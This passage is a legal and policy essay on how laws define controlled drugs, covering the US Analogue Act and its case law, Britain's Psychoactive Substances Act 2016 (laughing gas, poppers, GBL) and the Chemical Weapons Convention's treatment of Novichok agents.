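The definition, in section 802(32) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, has three clauses. The structure clause requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, so a copy of a drug in one of the three milder schedules does not count.

Under the effect clause, the drug must act on the central nervous system as a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen, and its effect must be substantially similar to or greater than that of some Schedule I or II drug, so a seller can't escape the law by offering something stronger. Courts have also considered what a compound becomes in the body. A chemical called GBL has no effect of its own, but the body quickly converts it into GHB, a controlled depressant. In a case that reached the Eleventh Circuit, the trial judge reasoned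 that nobody would have a reason to swallow GBL except for this conversion. The sellers argued that the Act was too vague to apply to GBL, but according to Stackhouse they lost.

The representation clause covers a drug that a particular person represents as having such an effect, or intends to have one, whatever the drug really does. The same powder could therefore meet the clause when one person has it but not when another does.

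The definition of an analogue excludes drugs already on a schedule, because the ordinary law covers them, and medicines with an approved new drug application. People with permission to test a new drug on patients are exempt as long as they keep to the terms of that permission. The definition also excludes substances to the extent that nobody intends them for human consumption.

The Act treats a drug that meets the definition as a Schedule I drug, the strictest category. MPPP was an alternative to meperidine, a painkiller in Schedule II, yet the Act would put MPPP in Schedule I. When the DEA was deciding how to schedule MDMA, an administrative law judge heard 33 witnesses and recommended Schedule III, although the head of the DEA rejected the recommendation. An analogue prosecution has no stage at which an official considers whether a milder schedule would suit the drug.

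Congress left unclear how the definition's three clauses combine. The word "or" joins the effect clause to the representation clause, but no conjunction joins the structure clause to either. Prosecutors argued that satisfying any one clause was enough, so a similar structure alone would make a drug an analogue, even if it had no effect on anyone.

A federal judge in Colorado, Babcock (1992), gave the most thorough early answer in *United States v. Forbes*. Babcock accepted that the prosecutors' reading had some appeal as simple grammar but thought it led to absurd results. It would make concentrated caffeine or alcohol an analogue based on effect alone, and powdered sugar an analogue based only on someone passing it off as cocaine. A case similar to the sugar example did arise in *United States v. Clifford*, where Ellis (2002) had to deal with an analogue charge against three men who had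 sold pills as MDMA that contained none.

Babcock also found an "and" after the structure clause in the bill that the House of Representatives had considered. The House report explained that the bill would not cover coffee, which is a stimulant but does not chemically resemble a controlled drug. The final Act omitted the "and", "inexplicably" in Babcock's view. The Senate's version was looser and required either a similar structure or a design meant to produce a similar effect, but the text Congress passed followed the House bill almost word for word. Babcock also argued that the word "which" at the start of the later clauses refers back to "chemical structure". This is the least convincing part of the opinion, since the substance, not its structure, stimulates people.

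Babcock concluded that a drug is an analogue only if it has a similar structure to a listed drug and either has a similar effect or is sold by someone who claims or intends that it does. Most courts have since adopted this two-part reading. The government accepted it in the Supreme Court in 2015, and the justices assumed it was right without deciding the question.

The two-part reading protects people who handle harmless chemical relatives of listed drugs, and it keeps the Act from covering coffee. But it also shows drug makers how to avoid the Act. Synthetic cannabinoids act on the same brain receptor as THC, but many are not chemically cannabinoids, as Stackhouse notes. Such a compound can reproduce the effect of cannabis without resembling THC, so prosecutors need another listed drug to compare it with. The Act therefore has the same weakness as a class-wide definition, because a supplier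 can switch to another chemical family.

### Incense, bath salts and "not for human consumption"

Section 813 covers even the closest copy of a listed drug only "to the extent intended for human consumption". This condition leaves room for industrial and laboratory uses. The Sixth Circuit, in a case that later courts have often followed, also thought that the condition discouraged arbitrary enforcement, because the police have to show what the seller intended.

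Sellers thought the condition would let them avoid the law. From the late 1990s, websites offered hallucinogens as "research chemicals", and from about 2008 shops sold synthetic cannabinoids as incense and stimulants as bath salts. Rannazzisi also lists plant food, jewellery cleaner and badger repellent among the supposed uses. The packets usually carried a warning that the contents were not for human consumption.

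The warning was seldom convincing, because sellers also had to let customers know what the product was for. In 2004 the DEA arrested ten people and seized five websites in an operation against research-chemical suppliers. According to Stackhouse, the suppliers had advertised beside newspaper articles about drug use and discussed consumption with customers by email. Some customers, supposedly researchers, had email addresses such as "psychedelic_stoner". In New York in 2011, investigators arrested nine shop employees who had told undercover agents how to take bath salts.

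Congress wrote this kind of reasoning into the law in 2018. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues* now sets out six factors that a court may consider, along with anything else relevant:

- how the seller marketed, advertised and labelled the substance;
- whether it is any use for the advertised purpose;
- how its price compares with the normal price of the product it is supposed to be;
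- whether someone diverted it from lawful channels or made, imported or distributed it secretly;
- whether the defendant knew, or should have known, that people would swallow, inhale or inject it;
- whether someone made or sold it with the intent to avoid existing drug laws.

Most of these concern whether the cover story makes sense. Synthetic cannabinoids have no scent, so they add nothing to incense. A Virginia video shop bought "bath salts" for $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70, more than anyone would pay for real bath salts.

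The last factor is unusual because an attempt to get round the list counts as evidence against the seller, though only on the question of consumption. A seller who admits to avoiding the schedules has still committed no offence under the Act if the compound's structure is too different from that of any listed drug.

Under the 2018 amendment, evidence that a substance was not marketed or labelled for human consumption is also not enough, by itself, to show that it was not intended for human consumption. Without this rule, a seller could evade the Act just by labelling a drug "not for human consumption". A real supplier of laboratory chemicals can still use its labels as evidence, together with its customer records and prices.

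### Forbes and the DEA's two chemists

Babcock had to interpret the definition because prosecutors had charged Damon Forbes and several others with distributing AET. The drug company Upjohn had introduced AET as an antidepressant in 1960, then withdrawn it because of toxic side effects. In 1992 it was not on any schedule, and two chemical manufacturers would sell it to anyone. The defendants had allegedly bought theirs from one of these companies and received it by post. The case was the government's first prosecution over AET under the Act.

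The prosecution compared AET with DMT and DET, two hallucinogens in Schedule I. Two pharmacologists from the University of Colorado concluded for the defence that neither AET's structure nor its effects were substantially similar to theirs. Frank Sapienza, a DEA chemist, disagreed, because all three compounds belong to one chemical family and produce some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. But Roger Ely, also a DEA chemist, looked at a part of the molecule where AET differs from the other two and testified that the structures were not substantially similar. Sapienza accepted that reputable scientists disagreed even about how to judge substantial similarity.

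Boulder police had arrested Forbes in 1990 for selling AET, among other things. Colorado had no analogue law, so the local prosecutor passed the case to the federal authorities, who declined it because of Ely's opinion. Forbes obtained the government's paperwork through his state case and read in it that its chemists disagreed about AET and that its lawyers had decided not to prosecute.

The defendants asked Babcock to dismiss the charges, arguing that the Act was unconstitutionally vague. Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair warning of what it prohibits. The law must also set a clear enough standard to stop police, prosecutors and juries from making up their own rules.

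Babcock found that the Act, as applied to AET, neither gave fair warning nor prevented arbitrary enforcement. On fair warning, he reasoned that nobody could have found out whether AET was an analogue, and he contrasted the case with two others. In one, the defendant could have found out what "cocaine base" meant because scientists agreed on the term. In the other, a woman excluded from a military reservation could have found out where its boundary lay. On arbitrary enforcement, Babcock observed that nothing had changed between 1990 and 1992 except the prosecutors and the chemists they chose. The government had also taken no action against the company that sold the drug.

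Babcock read the Act as aimed at chemists who alter listed molecules. The defendants had bought an old antidepressant from a catalogue rather than designing a drug, which counted in their favour.

Babcock's ruling left the Act in force and applied only to AET, on what the judge called the "unique facts" of the case. In 1993 the Drug Enforcement Administration resolved the uncertainty by using its temporary scheduling power to list AET, so the drug's legal status no longer depended on its similarity to another drug. The agency cited AET's continued uncontrolled availability and possible damage to the nervous system.

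### McFadden and what a seller must know

Babcock had assumed that prosecutors did not need to prove that a defendant knew a drug was similar to an illegal one. Appeal courts disagreed about this for years, until the Supreme Court took up the case of Stephen McFadden, a construction foreman and furniture salesman from Staten Island.

McFadden supplied stimulants to the Virginia video shop under names such as "Alpha" and "The New Up". In the summer of 2011, police made two undercover purchases there and confronted the owner, who agreed to help them. She then ordered five more shipments while officers recorded her phone calls. Laboratory tests found three unlisted stimulants: MDPV, methylone and 4-MEC.

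McFadden had tried to stay within the law as he understood it. He checked the list of controlled drugs on the DEA's website, which at that time carried no warning about analogues. As soon as he heard that the DEA had put MDPV and methylone in Schedule I on 21 October 2011, he destroyed his stock of both, and he later refused to sell them to an undercover agent. He went on selling 4-MEC until his arrest in February 2012. Yet some of his labels stated that the contents included no listed drugs "or analogues" of them, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony that he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

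The trial judge told the jury to convict McFadden if he had knowingly distributed a substance with effects substantially similar to those of a controlled drug, if its structure was also substantially similar, and if he meant people to consume it. The jury did not have to decide whether he knew about the drugs' structure or their legal status. It convicted him on all nine counts, and he received 33 months in prison. The Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions.

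In June 2015 the Supreme Court set that judgment aside. Justice Thomas's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, starts from the ordinary drug law, under which prosecutors must prove that a dealer knew he was selling "a controlled substance". Since the Analogue Act requires courts to treat analogues as controlled substances, the same requirement applies to them. Prosecutors can prove this knowledge in either of two ways.

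Prosecutors can prove that the defendant knew the drug was controlled, under the schedules or the Analogue Act, even without knowing which drug it was. Justice Thomas gives the example of a courier who distributes a white powder, knowing only that it is on the schedules.

Prosecutors can instead prove that the defendant knew the features that make the drug an analogue, even if the defendant had never heard of the Act. Such a defendant is like a dealer who knows that a packet contains heroin but not that heroin is illegal. Ignorance of the law does not excuse the heroin dealer, and Thomas saw no reason to treat the seller of an analogue differently.

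The Court rejected both sides' proposed tests. The government argued that a defendant need only know the drug was illegal or regulated under some law, but that could include laws unrelated to drug control. McFadden argued that prosecutors must always prove the defendant knew the drug's structure and effects, which would have excused the courier.

Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. Someone can know exactly what a little-known drug is without knowing its legal status. Roberts gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that people also take for pleasure, and challenged readers to say which one is controlled (it is hydrocodone).

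The case then went back to the Fourth Circuit, which had to decide whether a properly instructed jury would certainly have convicted. In *United States v. McFadden*, Keenan (2016) wrote for the court that such a jury might not have found that McFadden knew the drugs were controlled. His labels and evasive behaviour suggested that he knew, but he had checked the list and stopped selling anything on it, so jurors could reasonably have believed that he thought the rest was lawful.

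McFadden's recorded calls were evidence that he knew what drugs he was selling. In one on 25 August 2011, he named MDPV and 4-MEC, described a blend containing 4-MEC and compared his products to cocaine and crystal meth. Keenan also counted his visit to the DEA website against him, because he could not have compared his products with a list of chemical names without knowing what was in them. The court upheld the six convictions that the calls supported and overturned the three for earlier shipments, when he might not yet have known what he was selling. He petitioned the Supreme Court again, but it declined to hear the case in April 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States*.

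His second petition raised a question that the 2015 ruling had left open: whether someone who knows a drug's name and effects also knows the features that make it an analogue, including its chemical structure, which few shopkeepers know. The Fourth Circuit thought that McFadden knew enough, but the Tenth Circuit took a stricter view in *United States v. Makkar*. Brisson reports that the sellers in that case had told employees not to discuss smoking the "incense", while encouraging them to smoke it and describe the effects. The Tenth Circuit found no evidence that the sellers knew the chemical composition, and the trial court had to acquit them.

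Brisson fears that, on this view, prosecutors could prove knowledge of a drug's features only against the chemist who made it, and most of these chemists work abroad. This fear may be overstated, because prosecutors can still prove that a seller knew the drug was controlled. Concealment, evasive answers to the police and knowledge that customs officers seize the product are evidence of that.

### Whether sellers can know the law in advance

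The vagueness objection applies beyond the facts of *Forbes*. It starts from the claim that chemistry has no agreed measure of substantial similarity. Chemists can establish a compound's structure exactly, but their judgment of how similar two structures are depends on which features they compare and how much weight they give each one. Brisson describes two main approaches in court. Some experts compare only the arrangement of the atoms, often on two-dimensional diagrams, while others also consider what the drugs do. The Act doesn't specify which approach to use.

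If there is no agreed measure of similarity, experts can disagree in good faith, and jurors without scientific training have to choose between them. A verdict also applies only to its own case, so the government has to prove similarity again in the next prosecution, even for the same compound. One jury could convict a seller of 4-MEC and another could acquit.

The objection is that a seller cannot know beforehand whether a sale is a crime. Anyone can look up whether a drug is listed, but to know whether an unlisted drug counts as an analogue, the seller would have to predict which expert a future jury will believe.

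This conclusion does not hold for every drug, because some pairs of compounds are so similar that no expert disputes the likeness. The Eleventh Circuit relied on this in *United States v. Carlson* (Logan 1996), which involved a group that had made MDMA by the kilogram in Mexico, Panama and Brazil. Nobody disputed that MDMA was substantially similar to MDA, and one defendant had helped move a laboratory from California to Mexico when MDMA first became illegal. The court distinguished *Forbes* because the government in that case had conceded that scientists did not agree. Courts normally judge vagueness on the facts before them, so a defendant in a clear case can't rely on the existence of unclear ones.

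In a Virginia case about two hallucinogens, AMT and "Foxy", however, Morgan found in *Opinion and Order* that the Act was clear enough, both in general and for those drugs. The Fourth Circuit agreed, though it acknowledged that experts had disagreed about structural similarity in their testimony. Disagreement between experts is therefore not enough to defeat a prosecution. *Forbes* was different because the government's own chemists disagreed and its lawyers had already turned the case down.

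The usual answer to the objection is that the knowledge requirement protects innocent people. It does protect a shop assistant who believes the packets contain incense, or a courier who does not know what is in a parcel. The Supreme Court relied on this in *McFadden*, noting that such a requirement reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion.

The knowledge requirement gives less protection to someone who knows what the product is and honestly thinks it legal. Thomas's comparison with heroin is strained here, because the ignorant heroin dealer could have checked the schedules and found heroin there. McFadden did check, and his products were not listed. Requiring proof that the defendant knew the drug was controlled would fully answer the objection. If prosecutors need only prove that the defendant knew its name and effects, sellers must still guess how similar is too similar.

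Another answer is that people who design a product to avoid a list have notice of the risk. Stackhouse suggests that anyone with the skill to design a drug for human use can tell whether it is substantially similar to a controlled one. That is too strong, since DEA chemists could not agree about AET. A weaker version is more persuasive. Someone who starts from a banned drug and looks for the smallest change that will make it legal knows the result will be close to the line and can choose to stay further away. This argument is fair to the MDMA manufacturers in *Carlson*, but it has much less force against a buyer who found AET in a chemical catalogue.

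McFadden falls somewhere between them. In the recorded call he described "Alpha" as the replacement for MDPV, as someone getting round a ban might, but he also dropped each product once it was banned, as a law-abiding shopkeeper would. The objection seems right in the few cases where the chemistry is disputed and the defendant neither designed the drug nor knew it was controlled. It does not justify striking down the whole Act, and few judges other than Babcock have accepted it even for a single compound.

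### Proposals to replace or repair the test

Kau's proposal focuses on the structure clause. At a time of panic, Congress had replaced a list with a standard, which gave a very large number of compounds the same legal status as heroin. Twenty years later, doctors were beginning to reconsider the medical value of some of them. Kau argues for a definition that combines rules with a standard. Such a statute might specify some structural changes that always count as similar and leave only the rest to a jury. Sellers and researchers would then have firm answers for the most common compounds.

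Stackhouse made a related proposal to write definitions using the software companies use to design medicines. The definitions would be specific enough to give notice of what is banned but would still cover compounds nobody has made. Exemptions would protect research and other legitimate uses.

Brisson would replace the Act with class-wide bans, one for each type of synthetic drug. A laboratory test could then show whether a compound was illegal, and prosecutors would not have to prove substantial similarity or an intent that people consume the drug. Brisson's model is a 2013 Rhode Island law that covers seven structural classes of synthetic cannabinoids and includes a catch-all provision. Until Congress acts, Brisson recommends that federal prosecutors bring more analogue cases to dispel the belief that these drugs are legal. Brisson also recommends that the DEA run a national database where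 hospitals, poison centres, police and researchers could report new drugs.

The class-wide bans would give clearer notice than the Act does and end most arguments between experts. They would also raise the same problem with harmless and untested compounds as the fentanyl rule. Brisson expects chemists to find it slow and expensive to leave a banned class. The later moves from fentanyl analogues to nitazenes and then to orphines give reason to doubt this, at least for opioids. Stackhouse had already reported in 2012 that incense and bath salts remained on sale in states with similar generic bans.

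The database looks like the easiest improvement, since it doesn't require creating a new crime. It could also shorten the DEA's wait for evidence of abuse before temporarily listing a drug.

### Why officials still list drugs the Act may cover

In December 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration (2025) proposed permanent Schedule I control for a single compound, CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic cannabinoid that it had controlled temporarily since December 2023. The compound joined Schedule I in 2026, according to PRIA's *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical*. Part of the reason for the proposal was the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which requires the United States to control certain drugs. The analogue law is an awkward way to meet that duty because it leaves juries to decide case by case whether a drug is illegal.

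A more general reason is that analogue cases are harder to prove. A laboratory report can identify a listed drug, but an analogue case also needs expert witnesses, whom the fentanyl rule let prosecutors do without, and evidence that the seller meant people to consume the drug. Brisson argues that prosecutors with limited staff prefer cases that are easier to prove, because those defendants are more likely to plead guilty. Several ordinary drug cases may take no more work than one analogue case.

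The burden grew as the number of drugs increased. American forensic laboratories reported synthetic cannabinoids 15 times in 2009, involving two compounds, and more than 41,200 times in 2012, involving 56 compounds. Rannazzisi told the Senate that the Act had worked against small domestic laboratories, because the police could find the chemist and close the operation. It deterred large manufacturers in Asia much less. Listing a new drug does not bring those manufacturers within reach either, but it simplifies the case against their American distributors.

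The Act did not keep these drugs out of shops. Calls to poison centres about bath salts rose from 304 in 2010 to 6,138 in 2011, although the stimulants in them probably met the definition of an analogue. Greater awareness may explain some of this twentyfold rise, but not all of it. Federal agents made 90 arrests and seized five million packets in a national operation in July 2012, but by then the products had been sold openly for about four years.

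Sellers use the notice a listing gives them. Brisson cites a case in which the defendants switched to unlisted substitutes immediately after the DEA's order against mephedrone. The Analogue Act can apply to such substitutes from the first sale, and to sales of a drug made before it was listed. McFadden was convicted partly for shipments of MDPV and methylone made before October 2011.

The Act can also cover a drug whose listing has been struck down. In 1987 a federal appeal court threw out the DEA's rule listing MDMA because the agency had used the wrong legal test, and a valid rule did not take effect until March 1988. The defendants in *Carlson* argued that for much of that time MDMA had been neither a listed drug nor an analogue. Logan held that MDMA automatically became an analogue when the rule was thrown out.

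Each new listing can widen what the Act covers, because it gives prosecutors another drug to compare new compounds with. A compound that only distantly resembles anything on the schedules today may closely resemble a drug the DEA adds next year.

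## Defining a controlled thing by its effect or purpose

Lists, chemical families and the American similarity test all depend on a drug's structure, so a chemist can escape them by making a different enough molecule. A legislature can prevent this by defining the drug by what it does to people instead. Britain tried this in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which came into force on 26 May of that year. The older Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 works from a list. In *R v Chapman & Ors* (2017), the Court of Appeal called the process of adding to that list cumbersome and said it encouraged producers to invent new drugs or slightly alter old ones.

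### What the British Act covers

The UK Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* defines a psychoactive substance as anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" in someone who consumes it, unless the Act exempts it. A substance has this effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state. A person consumes a substance by letting it or its fumes enter the body in any way, so selling it as a vapour instead of a pill does not take it outside the definition.

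The Act has seven exemptions: drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act, medicines, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco products, caffeine and food. Without them, it would apply to ordinary sales of alcohol and coffee. The drafters also tried to stop people from hiding new drugs in exempt products. An alcoholic drink loses its exemption if it contains another psychoactive substance, and food loses its exemption if someone has added a psychoactive substance without authorisation.

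Making, supplying, importing or exporting a psychoactive substance, or possessing one with intent to supply it, is an offence with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possessing one for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody. Prosecutors must also connect the substance with drug-taking. To convict a supplier, for example, they must prove that the supplier knew someone was likely to consume it for its psychoactive effects, or was reckless about whether they would. Labelling a packet "plant food" therefore gives little protection to a shopkeeper who knows that customers take the contents as a drug.

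### Capacity, effect and purpose

Laws described as banning drugs by their effect can use three different tests. A capacity test depends on whether a thing could produce the effect, an actual-effect test on whether it has done so, and a purpose test on what somebody intends to do with it. The British Act defines the substances it covers by capacity and limits most of its offences by purpose or likely use. It does not require any actual effect, so the police can seize a packet that nobody has opened. A law that defined an AI model by what it can do would also use a capacity test.

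The table shows how the tests apply to coffee, the industrial solvent GBL and chlorine. The relevant effect is a change in mental state for coffee and GBL, and poisoning for chlorine.

| | Could it have the effect? | Has it had the effect? | Does someone intend the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Yes | Yes, whenever it makes someone more alert | Often, since many people drink it to wake up |
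| GBL | Yes, if someone swallows it | Not while it is cleaning machinery | Depends on the buyer |
| Chlorine | Yes | Only after an accident or an attack | Not at a waterworks, but yes if someone plans an attack |

A capacity test covers GBL, chlorine and coffee. A test of actual effect would make the police wait until someone was drugged or poisoned, which defeats the object of banning a dangerous substance in advance. A purpose test works well for GBL and chlorine because it distinguishes factories from drug dealers and waterworks from attackers. But it doesn't distinguish coffee from an illegal stimulant, since people take both for much the same reason. Coffee is legal under the British Act only because Parliament exempted it.

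### Proving that a substance is psychoactive

Prosecutors need scientific evidence that a substance can produce a psychoactive effect. A forensic laboratory first matches the seized sample to a reference standard, a sample of known identity. If scientists have already tested that compound in vitro (outside a living body), the Home Office (the interior ministry) supplies statements about the tests and statements from an expert witness. If the compound has not been tested, the police must commission the tests before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018).

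A new drug is therefore illegal from its first sale, but prosecutors may not be able to prove it for some time. American officials gave a similar reason for leaving effects out of their definition of fentanyl-related substances. But later prosecutions can reuse the results. Experts also don't have to judge how closely the drug resembles another one, a judgment that caused much trouble under the American analogue law.

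Defendants in several synthetic cannabinoid cases argued that the tests did not show that the drugs could affect people, but Crown Court judges held that the Act covered the drugs. In *Chapman*, the defence tried to introduce a paper by the pharmacologist David Nutt, who argued that only a brain-imaging study of human volunteers could prove that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) acts directly on the brain. The Court of Appeal refused to admit the paper, holding that the law does not require that kind of proof and noting that Nutt had not explained how the gas produces its well-known anaesthetic effects. Nutt's standard would have made the Act very hard to use against new drugs, since few ethics committees would let researchers give an unknown street drug to volunteers.

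### Laughing gas

Nitrous oxide caused more trouble because it has several legitimate uses. Dentists and midwives use it for pain relief, and caterers buy it in small canisters for whipping cream. Recreational users typically empty the same canisters into balloons and inhale the gas.

In 2017 some defendants argued that nitrous oxide was exempt as a medicine. Judges in two cases agreed, as reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures*. After the publicity, four men convicted of possessing the gas with intent to supply it asked to appeal.

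The Court of Appeal rejected their applications. It followed European case law under which a medicine must have some benefit for health and courts must consider the circumstances of each case. The judges held that canisters made for caterers and intended for recreational use were not medicines, though they accepted that the same gas is a medicine when supplied for medical purposes.

Purpose also mattered to the offence itself. The police had found 13,800 canisters in a storage unit belonging to Sonny Chapman, who said that nearly all his stock was for his catering business. The prosecution had to disprove this. Balloons are not needed for whipping cream, and all four men had them with their canisters.

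Britain nevertheless put nitrous oxide on the ordinary list in November 2023, as a Class C drug under the 1971 Act. In 2021 the government had asked its scientific advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), to review the question, and in February 2023 it told them to finish by the end of the month. The ACMD advised against listing the gas, but ministers went ahead, citing antisocial behaviour and the nerve damage that heavy use can cause.

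Supplying nitrous oxide for recreational use was already illegal, so the listing did not close a gap in the definition. But the 2016 Act had no general possession offence, so the police could do little about people who were only inhaling the gas. The Act had not visibly reduced use either. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, 2.3% of people aged 16 to 59 reported taking nitrous oxide in the past year in 2013/14, and 2.4% in 2016/17. Listing made possession an offence, but only for people who intend to inhale the gas for its effects or pass it on for that use. Cooks and hospitals can still use it, so the law applies a purpose test even to the listed drug.

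### Poppers

Alkyl nitrites, or poppers, are liquids whose vapour gives a short high and relaxes certain muscles. Gay and bisexual men use them to make anal sex easier and less likely to cause injury. *Poppers: the politics of exemption* analysed 11,566 responses to an English festival survey and found that gay men were significantly more likely than others to report using them.

In 2016 the ACMD concluded that poppers were not psychoactive as the Act defined the term. It took the definition to require a direct action on the brain, and poppers were thought to work by widening blood vessels outside the brain's protective barrier. The minister accepted this and said law enforcement agencies would be asked to follow the advice (Bradley (2016), in *Minister Bradley to Professor Les Iversen*).

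But the Act's definition does not mention direct action, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Rochester*, another nitrous oxide case, that indirect effects also count. According to the ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites* (2024), the ruling brought poppers within the Act and left it unclear whether selling them was lawful. The Home Secretary, who favoured exempting poppers, asked for advice in August 2020. The ACMD recommended an exemption in May 2024, when the list of exempt substances had still not changed.

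Shops sold poppers openly as room deodorisers, nail polish removers and leather cleaners, often with a label reading "not for inhalation". The ACMD warns that such labels may lead people to swallow the liquid, which is much more dangerous than inhaling it. When an offence depends on a product's purpose, sellers have a reason to conceal how people use the product, so they can't print instructions for using it more safely.

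### A solvent with a false label

GBL illustrates the risk of controlling a product with a large industrial market by its purpose. GBL and a related chemical, 1,4-BD, are Class B drugs under the 1971 Act, but anyone may handle either without a licence unless they know or believe that someone will swallow it (other than as a food flavouring). Criminals have used these drugs to incapacitate people before raping, robbing or murdering them.

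In 2020 the ACMD recommended abolishing this exemption because dealers were selling the drugs as "cleaning products", but industry objected. The Home Office's *The control of Gamma-Butyrolactone (GBL) and 1,4-Butanediol (1,4-BD)* (2026), a consultation that closed on 11 November, proposes a compromise in which businesses would need a licence for high-purity GBL or 1,4-BD, but not for mixtures containing up to 70% of either. The 70% figure comes from an American rule. An alternative would set the limit at 99%.

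Dealers could try to get around a threshold, most obviously by diluting the drug. To prevent this, the proposal would require the rest of the mixture to include enough organic solvent. Under the 70% option, water and alcohol would not count towards the other 30%, and a mixture of the two drugs would not qualify for the exemption. A mixture would also lose its exemption if someone intended it to be swallowed.

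The 99% limit looks much weaker, since a dealer might need to add only a trace of solvent to evade it. The Home Office's central estimates put the annual cost to business at £142,200 for the 70% limit and £99,500 for the 99% limit. About £43,000 more a year nationwide seems a small price for a rule that is harder to evade, although the estimates leave out some compliance costs.

### What changed after the 2016 Act

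The Home Office's 2018 review compared conditions before and after the Act. It had no comparison group because the ban applied to the whole country at once. In December 2016 the government also moved one of the most popular groups, the third generation of synthetic cannabinoids, to the 1971 Act's list, which may explain some of the later changes.

The clearest effect was on open sales. Within six months, 31 "head shops", which sell drug paraphernalia, had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the new drugs. Of 104 British websites selling them, 68 had closed or stopped selling by the time the Act began, and another 17 said they had moved to the European Union. By August 2017 only three of the rest were still active. Enforcement of other laws before the Act came into force caused some of this decline, especially in Scotland and Northern Ireland, where officials had already shut down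 most of the retail trade.

Use of the new drugs also fell. The share of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had taken one in the past year dropped from 0.7% (about 244,000 people) in 2015/16 to 0.4% (about 143,000) in 2016/17. Among those aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. The decline came almost entirely from people who also took other illegal drugs, so higher prices and fewer places to buy are more plausible explanations than respect for the law. The survey did not detect a matching rise in the use of other drugs that year, but it could easily have missed one because far fewer people took the new drugs than took cannabis or cocaine.

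Household surveys leave out prisoners and most homeless people, and outcomes were worse for these groups. Street dealers took over much of the trade in synthetic cannabinoids. In Scotland, the share of surveyed prisoners who said they had used new drugs in prison rose from 11% in 2015 to 18% in 2017, although prison is the only setting where the Act punishes possession.

In England and Wales, deaths involving drugs that the Act covered when it began fell from 42 in the year to April 2016 to 30 in the following year, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend. In Scotland, deaths rose from 125 to 304, and 259 of the later deaths involved etizolam, a sedative, usually alongside drugs such as heroin. The Scottish increase was a failure of enforcement or of drug policy more generally, and a wider definition would not have helped, because selling etizolam for its effects was already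 illegal under the Act.

The government had also hoped to end the "cat and mouse" game in which new drugs replaced banned ones, but the review concluded that this had probably not happened. British laboratories identified eight previously unseen drugs in 2016/17, the same number as the year before. But the range on sale narrowed. A Welsh testing service found 73 different new drugs in the year after the Act began, down from 128 in the year before.

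One reason for inventing new drugs remained because the older law was stricter. Courts in England and Wales that imprisoned people in 2017 for possessing an unlisted drug with intent to supply gave them ten months on average. For producing or supplying a Class B drug, or possessing one to supply, the average was 19 months. In Katyal's price model, the expected punishment for the substitute was no longer zero, and the condition for switching became

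b(X) − b(Y) < e(X) − e(Y).

If the chances of arrest and imprisonment were the same, a dealer who switched from a Class B drug to an unlisted one would avoid nine months in prison. He would avoid the full 19 months if the substitute were legal. The incentive to switch was therefore smaller, but it remained. Chemists abroad also design drugs to avoid other countries' lists, and British law can't prevent that.

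The Home Office's review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the campaign group Transform, which had opposed the ban, read the same review as an admission of extensive failure. The two were largely emphasising different groups. The Act probably reduced casual use by making the drugs harder to buy, but it did much less for prisoners and homeless users. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?* concludes that the trade had moved elsewhere, as its author had expected.

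Ireland had passed a similar law in 2010, with a narrower definition. A substance must be able to cause dependence, hallucinations or a significant change in, for example, mood, awareness or movement. Most Irish head shops closed within months, but prosecutors won only a handful of convictions in the first five years. In *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016), Barrister Blogger saw no reason to expect enforcement to be easier in Britain. But courts in England, Wales and Scotland had convicted 183 people by early 2018. That is still a small number. In 2017, prosecutors in England and Wales brought 215 cases under the Act, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 Act.

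### Chemical weapons and the Novichok listing

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines chemical weapons by both what a chemical can do and what it is for. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under a rule known as the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

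Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists of chemicals, and a waterworks can store it by the tonne, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in bombs. The condition about quantity makes violations easier to prove, because a government that claims to need a toxic chemical for research will struggle to explain a stockpile far larger than any laboratory could use.

The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they serve a different purpose from the schedules in drug law. They set out which chemicals governments must declare and what inspectors should check. A chemical that isn't on the schedules is still illegal as a weapon.

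In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the same agent. The agent was not on any of the treaty's schedules, but the general purpose criterion already made it a chemical weapon. In November 2019 the treaty's members made their first addition to the schedules, agreeing to put Novichok agents on Schedule 1, the strictest list, from June 2020.

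The listing made the agents easier to monitor. A government may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must declare its production and accept inspections, and it may not transfer any of the chemicals to a country outside the treaty. The general purpose criterion provides little of this monitoring, because it doesn't specify which chemicals or laboratories to inspect. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

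In August 2020, two months after the listing took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, found a nerve agent similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the schedules. Nobody has shown that the attackers chose it for that reason. The agent fell outside the rules on declaration and routine inspection but was still banned, because the schedules do not define what counts as a chemical weapon.

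### Similar structure or similar effect in sport

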